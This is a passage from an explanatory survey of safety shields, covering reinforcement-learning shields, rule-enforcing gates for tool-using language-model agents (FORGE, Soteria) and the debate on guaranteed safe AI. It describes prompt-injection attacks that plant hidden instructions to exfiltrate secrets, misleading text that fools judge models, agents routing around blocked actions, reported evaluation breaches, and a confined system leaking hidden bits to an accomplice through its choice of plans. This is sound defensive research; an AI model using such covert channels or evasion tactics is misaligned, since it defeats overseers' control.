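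A shield that allows only actions that are safe in every state of the set can still let the agent reach a set where no such action exists. Imagine a drone in a cloud, flying too fast to stop, that could be in either of two narrow streets, one bending left and the other right. Each state is safe on its own because the drone only has to follow the bend, but no action is safe in both, so the shield has to keep the drone out of the cloud in the first place. Carr and colleagues therefore use shields that treat the sets themselves as states and allow an action only if every set that could follow is winning. There can be exponentially many sets, so they use a solver for logical formulas to find the winning ones.

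Whether a policy can avoid unsafe states with certainty depends on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. The shield can therefore tolerate a partly wrong model, and two of the paper's theorems state the limits. If the specification only forbids certain states, the model must contain every transition that can happen, but it may also contain some that can't. If the drone must also reach a destination, the model must contain exactly the real transitions. An imaginary transition could make a dead end look like a way through, and the shield would then let the drone fly into it.

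In experiments by Carr and colleagues, an agent given the set of possible states but no shield still explored unsafely. They also report that agents stayed safe after training if the shield was phased out gradually, whereas *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* found more violations after removing a shield. Both results are observations about particular agents, since the theorems cover only an agent whose shield is on.

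### Shields that rely on a camera

To update the set of possible states, the shield needs a list of the observations each state can produce. This list may be short for a distance sensor, but for a camera on an aircraft it would have to describe every image the camera could take from every position on a taxiway, in any light.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this by measuring how often a neural network misjudges the position. Their example is an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. It has five possible positions and three possible headings, which makes 15 states. They simulated the aircraft with a small wheeled robot and collected 5,500 images with known positions, setting aside 15% for calibration.

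The technique they use is *conformal prediction*, which turns a network's single answer into a set of answers. A basic version works as follows:

1. For each calibration image, record how little probability the network gave to the true state. This is the image's error score.
2. Sort the scores. With 825 images and a target of 95%, take the 785th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new image, keep every state whose error score would not exceed the cut-off.

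The resulting set contains the true state with at least 95% probability, even if the network is poor. A poor network produces larger sets. The shield then allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

The 95% figure depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration images and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds for independent images from the same source, but not if the new image comes from a different season or a camera with a dirty lens. Even when the condition holds, the figure is an average over all images. A network whose sets are right 99% of the time in normal light and 60% of the time in glare still reaches 95% if a tenth of the images have glare.

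The shield itself can also violate the condition, because it changes where the aircraft goes and so which images the camera takes. Scarbro and colleagues point out that data collected without the shield come from a different distribution. They suggest collecting new data with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating. They leave this to future work, along with safety proofs for an aircraft that can misjudge its position.

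What they do prove concerns perfect perception. If the risk after each allowed action can be kept to $\lambda$ and the shield never runs out of actions, the probability of an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

For the strictest limit they tested, $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound over 30 steps is 96%, which promises almost nothing.

To model imperfect perception, they counted how often the network produced each set in each true state and used a program to calculate outcomes over up to 30 steps. With 95% sets, the aircraft left the taxiway less often than with a shield that relied on the network's single answer, and it seldom reached a point where the shield allowed no action. With 99% or 99.5% sets, it left the taxiway even less often but was very likely to reach such a point. The shield combines lists of safe actions computed for perfect perception, so unlike Carr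 and colleagues' shields, it doesn't check whether an action could lead to such a point. An aircraft on the ground can stop and call for help, but one in the air would need another fallback.

The calculation also treats errors in successive images as independent given the true state. Glare usually lasts longer than one image, so real errors may come in runs, and a run of errors in the same direction could carry the aircraft off the taxiway.

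### Outcomes missing from the model

Wider ranges and larger sets help only with possibilities the designers have listed. In the wet-road example, the model contains a single value for the brakes, and no amount of testing on dry roads would have revealed another.

Samples alone can't even show that a listed state has no further outcomes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with this by assuming a minimum probability for every real transition, because the data can't supply one. If the minimum is 1%, there is only about a 0.004% chance that 1,000 trials will miss a given transition that rare. If it is one in a million, about three million trials are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the transition at least once.

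Another approach is to check during operation whether the model still fits. Fulton and Platzer did this in 2018 with a theorem-prover method they call *justified speculative control*. Their software derives two checks from the proof that a controller is safe. One tests whether the proof covers the proposed action, and the other tests whether the model's equations allow what just happened. As long as reality fits the equations, the agent may choose only actions that the proof covers, and the safety guarantee holds. When reality departs from the equations, the agent stops pursuing its task and tries, without that guarantee, to learn its way back to a situation that the model describes.

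On the wet road, the second check works as designed but detects the problem too late to prevent a crash. The shield starts braking 10 metres from the wall. A tenth of a second later, the speed should have fallen to 9.5 m/s, but it is 9.7, so the check detects the mismatch. By then the wall is 9 metres away and the car needs 15.7 metres to stop. The crash was already unavoidable on the real road before the car began braking, but the check could not have detected this earlier because everything had matched the model until then.

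Detecting a mismatch helps only if the system is still in the real winning region at that point and the fallback works in the real world as well as in the model. The car could improve its chances by briefly testing its brakes 30 metres from the wall, which would leave plenty of room to stop on the wet road. But if ice limited braking to 1 m/s², the car would need 50 metres to stop, and the test would come too late. To decide when to test, the designers need a lower limit on the car's braking deceleration, which is another assumption about the world. A mismatch may also produce no warning. If a camera doesn't register a glass door, every observation fits the model of an empty corridor until the collision.

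### Shields built on learned models of motion

If the designers cannot write the environment model, the agent can learn one. The 2023 shields for Atari games did this with neural networks. Francesco Belardinelli and Alexander Goodall, who developed those shields, have since looked for a learned model that supports a proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error. The margin is small near situations the system has already encountered and grows with distance from them.

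The shield works like model predictive shielding, except that when it simulates the backup controller, it tracks a region of states instead of a single path. At each of the next $N$ steps, the shield calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the real state with probability $1-\varepsilon_t$. It allows the action if all the ellipsoids avoid the forbidden states and the last one lies within a set where the backup controller is known to keep the system safe.

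The allowances $\varepsilon_t$ add up over time. With one in 10,000 per step and 1,000 steps, the total risk is at most 10%. This bound rests on several assumptions:

- The designers already have the backup controller and a set in which it always keeps the system safe.
- Disturbances have known limits, the level of sensor noise is known, and the system's motion does not change abruptly from one state to a neighbouring one.
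- The margins of error are correct with a stated confidence.
- The predicted states have nearly a bell-shaped distribution, which the researchers checked empirically.

The first assumption is a large one for an environment described as unknown, because proving that a controller keeps a machine within a set requires knowing how the machine moves there. For their most complicated task, the researchers derived the backup controller from the simulator's equations. The shield therefore starts with a small region that someone already understands and learns how far beyond it the system can safely go.

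Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any task. In one obstacle course, an agent trained only with penalties earned an average reward of 34.2 and broke the rules every time, while the shielded agent earned 22.9 and never broke them. The shielded agents did commit violations early in training, because the model had too little data for its margins to be correct. The proof applies only once the margins are correct, so it doesn't cover the period when the model is least reliable.

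In the most complicated task, a hopping robot whose state has 11 dimensions, the shield intervened at every step. The robot received the full reward for not falling over, but the shield's constant intervention meant that the learned policy never controlled it. The researchers attribute this to the small set of states in which they could verify the backup controller.

A Gaussian process also can't widen its margins to account for a variable that isn't among its inputs. Suppose it learns from a hundred stops on a dry road, with speed and distance as its inputs. On a wet road, the speeds and distances are similar to those in the training data, so the margins stay narrow even though the predictions are wrong. The predictions stay wrong until data from the wet road correct them.

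### How far caution can go

A more cautious model can guard against these failures. For example, a model that allowed for every plausible road surface would have saved the car. This follows from the definition of a winning region, since a shield that keeps the agent safe against a set of possible environment behaviours also keeps it safe against any subset. However, adding possibilities to a model can make a safe state doomed but never the reverse, so the winning region stays the same or shrinks as the model becomes more cautious.

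The table shows what the shield lets the car do, depending on the weakest brakes the model allows for.

| Weakest braking allowed for | Distance needed to stop from 10 m/s | Highest safe speed 50 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 22.4 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 17.3 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 50 m | 10 m/s |
| 0.1 m/s² | 500 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 0 (brakes may fail) | never stops | 0 m/s |

The actual road is the same in every row of the table, and only the model's assumptions differ. Allowing for wet roads reduces the safe speed moderately, allowing for ice cuts it by more than half, and allowing for complete brake failure keeps the car parked. If the model also lets another vehicle hit a parked car, no state is safe and the winning region is empty.

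The experiments show the same effect in less extreme forms. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues got no shield when they had too few samples, larger sets of possible positions brought the taxiing aircraft to a halt, and the hopping robot's shield never let the policy act. How cautious a shield can be without blocking the task depends mainly on how much room the task leaves. A very crude model was enough for Alshiekh and colleagues' simulated car because it had plenty of space to turn. A car in traffic doesn't have that space, so its designers have to rule out some possibilities, such as the driver ahead suddenly reversing, and the guarantee holds only as long as none of them happens.

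## Shields for language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next. It acts by calling *tools*, other programs that can send an email, transfer money or change a database record. The language model is the policy, and each action it proposes is a tool call. A gate between the model and the tools is a post-posed shield, because it allows, blocks or replaces each proposed call before it takes effect.

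Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules:

- It never emails private data to anyone outside an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed amount to the same recipient in one day.
- It sends nothing after the user has revoked its access.

A gate can check the last two rules exactly. For the transfer limit, it keeps a daily total for each recipient, using a clock that the agent cannot change. If the limit is $1,000 and the assistant has already sent $900, the gate allows another $100 but blocks $200. For the third rule, it stores whether the user has revoked access. The first rule is harder to check. The gate can look up the recipient in a list, but deciding whether a paragraph of ordinary prose contains private data requires a judgement about its meaning, which can be wrong.

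### When refusing is safe

When a shield refuses a language-model agent's bank transfer, the account stays as it was. If the rules only forbid things the agent might do, the shield can keep refusing for as long as necessary, so the winning region contains every state in which the agent hasn't yet broken a rule. The shield therefore needs no lookahead and avoids the exponential search that limits other shields. A car keeps moving when its shield blocks an action, so that shield has to calculate whether a safe action will still be available later.

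In Ray's model, a refused call has no outside effect. This assumption fails when delay does harm. If an agent must answer every complaint within a day, a gate that keeps blocking its replies will cause a violation.

It also fails when the system is already in an unsafe state. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate on a simulated power grid that starts with overloaded lines, which a language-model agent needs several actions to relieve. The gate allowed an action only if it removed every overload at once. The grid recovered in none of 21 attempts because the gate blocked all the intermediate steps.

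Their own gate first tried each action on a copy of the simulator. It allowed the action if no new line became overloaded and no existing overload got noticeably worse. After a rejection, the agent could propose another action before the grid changed. The grid recovered in all 21 attempts with this gate and in one attempt without any gate.

Gates that checked only the total overload achieved at most 9 recoveries. The total can fall while one line gets worse. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though one overload nearly doubles. The successful gate still lets each overload grow by 5% per action, so an overload could grow by 48% over the eight steps of an attempt. That gate also had a perfect copy of the simulated grid, which a real grid operator would not have.

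### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray requires a gate to be correct, like any shield, and also *transparent*, which is a strict form of minimum interference. A transparent gate changes nothing if the agent's proposals obey the rule. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- The gate can always determine, from its memory and the information it receives, whether the calls so far and the proposed one comply with the rule.

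If both conditions hold, the gate blocks each call that would break the rule. The first condition is necessary because a rule that is not a safety property forbids some infinite sequence of calls even though every finite beginning of it could still be continued into a permitted sequence. A transparent gate must therefore allow every call in that sequence, and so allows the whole forbidden sequence.

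Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. As with the unauthenticated login, either decision can be wrong. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm, and if it allows the payment, it cannot take the money back when no confirmation follows. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate has to decide immediately. Replacing the payment with another call doesn't help. Designers can often avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before payment, which makes the rule a safety property.

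The theorem also covers the rule about private data, but only if the gate always receives correct information about whether a message contains any.

Rule writers also need to know whether a rule can ever block anything, because a mistake could keep it from ever applying and they could wrongly believe they are protected. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this for every rule if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so the algorithm would have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given point, which is impossible. Enforcing such a rule is still easy, since the gate only has to update the counters after each call.

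The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's counter is independent of the others. Many practical rules meet these restrictions, including the daily transfer limit and the rule about revoked access. Once a total has passed its limit, the exact amount no longer matters, so the analysis has to consider only finitely many values. It can also examine a single recipient, because the others cannot affect the result. The analysis needs only polynomial space, although it may still take exponential time.

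### When the gate has to judge meaning

A gate enforces the rule about private data with a *judge*, usually a second language model, that scores how likely each call is to break the rule. The gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls. Ray applies a classical theorem from statistics to this trade-off. For any given information about a call, each miss rate has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and combining judges that have the same information cannot lower it.

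More information can help if the judge can use it. Ray took 123 tool calls and made two versions of each, which differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored the version with the untrusted instruction as riskier in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a judge with 3 billion parameters, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

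Small error rates add up over many calls. If a judge misses 1% of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 50 violating attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%.$$

If a judge misses 1% of violations and one call in ten is a violation, the chance that it misses at least one over 50 calls is about 5%. To keep the risk at 5% when all 50 calls are violations, the judge may miss only about one in a thousand. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, which is unlikely to be fully true in practice, since an agent may repeat a call that the judge has already misjudged. Without that assumption, a judge that misses 1% of violations could have a risk as high as 50% when all 50 calls are violations.

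Ray also tried to certify miss rates, using a method related to the conformal one described for the taxiing aircraft. The test used 23 judges and 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. The instructions came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. At a target miss rate of 5%, the method set every judge's threshold so low that the judge blocked everything.

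The small sample is enough to explain this result. Ray calibrated on half of the examples at a time, which gave at most 18 violations. Even if a judge catches all 18, the method cannot certify a miss rate below 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so a perfect judge would also have had to block everything. The results at a 10% target are more informative: one of the better judges missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The test used only isolated instructions, so these figures may not apply to real tool calls with their full context.

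Calibration on ordinary violations also doesn't protect against someone trying to deceive the judge. Ray added a short misleading text to what the judge read, without changing the request. This raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. A certificate could account for such deception only if someone had proved a limit on how much it can raise the miss rate.

A further experiment ran an agent on AgentDojo with a gate in place. Each row of the table covers 949 attempted attacks.

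| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | – | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most of the attacks, but it blocked nearly four in five calls, and the agent completed 29% fewer tasks. The lenient gate barely affected the agent's work, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

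Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. In a paired comparison of 389 cases, the lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded that had failed without it. The strict gate prevented 34, and 5 others succeeded only with it. Ray's explanation is that blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Two agents can behave identically without a gate, yet after a refusal one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings of an agent without a gate therefore can't show how well the agent will work with one.

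### Tracing where information came from

A gate can sometimes check what an agent has already done instead of judging what its output means. For example, it is easy to check whether the agent read a private file before writing an email, even when it is hard to tell whether the email contains private data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system built on this idea.

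FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send company secrets to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send an email. The graph connects the email to both the untrusted document and the confidential file.

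Designers write their rules in Datalog, a simple logical language for querying databases. One rule blocks an action $a$ if it sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted and secret material:

$$\mathrm{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \mathrm{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \mathrm{Tainted}(a) \wedge \mathrm{HasSecret}(a).$$

Another rule passes the "tainted" label along the arrows, however many steps there are between the document and the email:

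$$\mathrm{Tainted}(e) \leftarrow \mathrm{DependsOn}(e,e') \wedge \mathrm{Tainted}(e').$$

Before each action, FORGE computes everything that follows from the rules and the recorded facts. This computation always ends, and in tests it typically took less than a millisecond. If the rules imply that the action is forbidden, FORGE blocks it and sends the agent the reason.

The shield guarantees that no action the rules forbid takes effect. Like any shield's guarantee, this holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate and the recorded facts are correct. Extra arrows in the graph, like extra behaviours in a sound abstraction, do not weaken safety, but a missing arrow could hide a leak.

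In a small test, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent secret plans to an outsider in all five attempts. With FORGE, the agent never leaked the plans and still sent the harmless email it was supposed to send. In another test, a group of agents reviewing drug safety made 40 queries to a government database without the required approval. FORGE prevented all such queries, and the group still reached the right answer in all 15 runs.

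On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. Some of the attacks counted as successes only led the agent to attempt a forbidden action, which FORGE blocked. Excluding those, the rate was 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE's gate did not check.

Some of FORGE's rules still depend on judging what text means. In airline customer-service tests, one rule allowed a cancellation only for certain reasons, so the software had to interpret the customer's message. The guarantee covers what FORGE does with that interpretation, but not whether the interpretation is right.

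### Checking the plan before the first call

A gate that can always refuse an action can always prevent the agent from breaking a "never" rule, but its refusals can leave the agent unable to finish its task. For example, an agent might cancel a booking and only then discover that the rules don't allow it to make the replacement. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a form of lookahead.

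Their system, Soteria, has the language model write a plan before it calls any tools. The plan is a small program with a set of stages, the tool call to make at each stage and the conditions for moving to the next. A verification program then tries to prove three things about it:

1. Every call meets the tool's requirements, for instance that a payment is positive.
2. The plan can never get stuck partway through.
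3. Every possible route through the plan obeys all the policy rules.

One airline rule requires the agent to check that a passenger hasn't already flown before it cancels a reservation. If a plan looks up the booking and cancels it without this check, the verifier rejects the plan and explains the fault, and the language model tries again. To keep plans short, Soteria lets the model combine ready-made, already verified plans for common procedures. In one airline test, this raised the share of planning attempts that produced a verified plan from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

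The proof about the plan assumes that the tools behave as described and that the agent follows the plan. Language models don't always follow the plan, and the verifier sometimes fails to prove a plan correct within the allowed number of attempts. Soteria therefore also has a gate that checks each tool call against the same rules. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan which steps remain.

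Plans also help with rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back to check it after writing it. The verifier can confirm that every successful route through the plan includes this step. The gate alone cannot make the agent take it, just as it cannot make a payer send a confirmation. Soteria checks for unfinished obligations at the end of the task, but an agent that crashes before then may leave the file unread.

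He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and computer work such as editing files. It had no violations, and on average it completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best competing methods.

The gate accounted for most of the reduction in violations. In the airline tests with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agents with unverified plans and no gate committed 27 violations in 50 tasks. Verifying the plans reduced this to 22, and adding the gate reduced it to zero. Adding the gate also raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 38% to 62%.

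He and colleagues appear to have counted violations using the same formulas that the gate enforces, so a working gate would result in zero violations almost by definition. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while checking the results. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Soteria enforces its formulas, but it doesn't test whether those formulas capture everything in the airline's written policy.

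### Turning written policies into formal rules

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them before a gate can enforce them. For Soteria, a language model drafted the formulas and the researchers compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 formulas for each of the three areas. Palumbo and colleagues recommend a similar comparison in both directions, to check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the policy.

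Language models write well-formed formulas much more reliably than formulas with the right meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of its translations were well formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, and planning problems are not safety rules, but safety rules can be mistranslated too, and a gate that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule can still allow what the policy's writers wanted to forbid.

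Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to automate the whole translation of an agent's instructions into rules. One language model writes the rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. A conventional program rejects rules that have faulty syntax, contradict each other or could never apply. Another language model then compares the meaning of the rules with the original text, and the process repeats until the rules pass. Only the conventional program's checks are exact, because a language model still judges whether the rules have the right meaning.

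Mondl and colleagues, who work for the company Sondera, applied their method to an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had turned 23 of the rules into code by hand. Mondl and colleagues say their method covers substantially more, but they give no exact count. They also added rules that the method would not have produced from the policy text alone, copying them from the earlier researchers' software.

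Their evidence for the wider coverage is that the new rules blocked more. They replayed recordings of agents and noted which runs contained a forbidden call. On ordinary tasks without an attack, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. A gate that blocked every change would have scored even higher, but it would also have blocked every legitimate change.

Many of these blocks may reflect real policy requirements. Two of the rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing a record. A live agent could have responded to the block by asking for confirmation, but the actions in a recording are fixed. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under their rules.

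### What enforcement costs

The most discouraging results come from a study described in Dantas and colleagues' survey. A gate blocked up to 94% of customer-service agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the gate refused an action, the agents often looked for another way to do the same thing, and many of the alternatives also broke the rules. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single study in one narrow area. The study also used only two fairly small language models.

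Results from other experiments are mixed. The table shows how many tasks agents completed with and without enforcement. The figures without enforcement include completed tasks in which the agent broke a rule.

| System | Tasks | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Airline service | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE | Retail service | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| FORGE, rules for individual actions | AgentDojo, no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
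| FORGE, stricter rules | AgentDojo, no attack | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline service | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6 | Retail service | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer work | 30.2% | 18.6% |

Enforcement seems to help when breaking a rule would also spoil the task. An airline agent that cancels a ticket in violation of policy also fails the customer-service test. If the gate blocks the cancellation and returns the reason, the agent can correct itself. In FORGE's airline tests, the improvement came from cases where the gate blocked at least one call, and in those cases the success rate rose by 31 percentage points.

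On AgentDojo, the rules often blocked steps that the task required. The stricter set blocked every consequential action after the agent had read untrusted content, such as an outsider's email. The other set checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its details came from. Agents completed almost twice as many tasks under this second set, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under either.

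Soteria's large gains in customer service depend partly on a weak starting point, which left a lot of room for improvement. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the retail tasks in He and colleagues' tests, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.4% in Palumbo and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. The two teams set up their agents differently, and He and colleagues limited how much the models could reason before acting.

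The survey also describes Agent-C, a system that has the language model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With OpenAI's GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that when enforcement reduces task completion, some of the reduction comes from refusing a call without offering an alternative.

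Preparing alternatives can make an agent more expensive to run. In the airline tests with Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria cost about $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 for the agent alone, because it wrote a new plan after every customer message. For computer work it needed only one plan per task, and the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

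## Can guarantees be extended to open environments?

Soteria's airline agents had a fixed set of tools, so its designers could list every action an agent might take. In an *open environment*, nobody can list all the relevant objects, actions and outcomes in advance. A household robot works in an open environment, because visitors bring objects its designers never considered and children find new uses for the robot. A board game and the hot-water tank are both closed environments.

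The same system can face a closed environment under one specification and an open one under another. For an assistant that may transfer at most $1,000 a day to any one recipient, the environment is closed because only transfers, recipients and dates matter. It becomes open if the specification is instead that the assistant must never harm its user, since almost anything might be relevant to that.

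### The argument that guarantees stop there

The case against guarantees in open environments has four premises:

1. A guarantee needs an environment model that omits no dangerous behaviour.
2. It needs a formal specification of the harm.
3. It needs a computation that finishes.
4. An open environment rules out at least one of these.

If all four are true, no guarantee can cover an open environment. Each of them faces a serious objection.

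### Modelling only what affects safety

An environment model can leave out whatever has no effect on safety, as the Pac-Man shield left out the dots. It can also allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set.

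Suppose a household robot must never be moving when it touches someone. In its model, people can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. The robot travels at 1 m/s and takes half a second and 0.25 metres to stop. A person can cover 1 metre in that time. If the robot brakes as soon as anyone comes within 1.25 metres, it will always have stopped before they touch. The designers don't need to know what people want or where they are going.

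However, designers need to know which features matter and how far these can vary. A child running at 4 m/s would reach the robot while it was still moving. The designers can fix this once they think of it, as those of the braking shield could have allowed for wet roads, but they can't set limits on a variable they don't know about. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gives an example from biology, saying that about 40% of the RNA in humans is still unknown. Adding "anything else may also happen" would make the model sound, but it would also empty the winning region.

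Physics often supplies usable limits, such as a maximum running speed, but nobody has a comparable limit on how a sentence can affect its reader. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defends their approach in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025). A commenter on the article asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. In the article itself, Ammann concedes that formally specifying safety seems intractable in a domain as open as natural language, and she doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots.

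### Specifying the harm

Designers who can't define a harm can often define a *proxy*, a simpler condition that usually goes along with it. For example, a gate can exactly enforce a cap on transfers. But an assistant limited to $1,000 per recipient per day could still lose $50,000 by sending $1,000 to each of 50 fraudsters. A cap on the daily total would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from paying a single forged invoice for $900.

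Dalrymple and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A proxy may match people's judgements of harm in normal situations but fail when a system optimises for it. So the better a system is at planning, the more accurate its specification has to be.

Sometimes harm is easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but a collision between a car and a pedestrian is easy to define from their positions. Part of the difficulty remains, because proving that the car avoids collisions requires an environment model that limits how wrong the camera can be about those positions.

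The two problems are even harder to separate for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. That would require a reliable way to extract a neural network's beliefs, which is also difficult.

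### Checking a proof instead of finding one

Exact search can take exponentially long, but a shield doesn't necessarily have to do the search itself. It can check a proof that someone else has found. For the car that moves in whole cells, the claim is that a state is safe if $d \ge v(v-1)/2$. To check it, suppose the condition holds and the car brakes from speed $v$ to $v-1$. The distance left is

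$$d-(v-1) \ \ge\ \frac{v(v-1)}{2}-(v-1) \ =\ \frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2},$$

which is exactly the room needed at the new speed. One line of algebra covers every moving car at every distance, however many states there are. A stationary car can simply stay where it is.

Finding the formula takes more insight than checking it, but an untrusted AI system can do it because the checker rejects faulty proofs. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes a checker with only 300 lines of Python code. It also reports that AI systems succeeded in writing programs with proofs of their correctness in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

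This helps only if the claim has a proof short enough to use, and even a true claim may not have one. Most computer scientists believe that short proofs do not always exist for the hardest games of the kind that shields have to solve. If a harmless action has no usable proof, a shield that accepts only actions proven safe must block it.

Tegmark's results, too, are about programs, whose behaviour is fixed by the rules of the programming language. Faster proof search doesn't provide the facts about the physical world that a guarantee for a household robot would need, such as how fast children run.

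Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the policy itself is hard to verify, because even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that a proof that treated the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would not apply to the real program. Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, agrees that direct verification is impractical for such models. In a comment on Ammann's article, he proposes a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world. The system's policy would search for solutions and submit a proof with each one, and the gatekeeper would act as a shield, letting a solution through only if its proof is valid.

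### Closing the interface

Designers can also try to keep the agent out of the open environment. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proven statements to a library. This makes the system's environment closed, even though the computer's physical surroundings are still open.

The guarantee then depends on every output passing through the interface, and on both the software and the hardware working as specified. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Assumed boundaries also failed in practice in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company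 Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

An interface that works perfectly can still leak information its designers didn't intend to release. Suppose a confined system plans delivery routes, and 1,024 plans satisfy the specification equally well. Each time the system chooses one, it can send 10 bits of hidden information to an accomplice outside. Over a thousand requests, it could send 10,000 bits, enough for a short computer program.

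Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the solution is both correct and unique. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Designers could ensure uniqueness by asking for the cheapest plan, with a fixed rule for ties, but proving that no cheaper plan exists may be much harder than proving that a plan is acceptable. Ammann also suggests the weaker requirement of limiting how much information the choice of solution can convey.

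People can also get around the limits of a closed interface. Hatfield-Dodds expects that if a company releases a tool that only answers questions, someone will ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. A simple loop that carries out the commands and asks again turns the tool into an agent. The proof about the tool's interface doesn't cover what the robot does.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

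*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is the fullest case for extending guarantees to powerful AI systems in general. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, because testers may miss serious failures. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

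"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three parts. The *world model* is an environment model. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. A system whose shield gives an absolute guarantee fits this definition, and so does one verified entirely before it is switched on.

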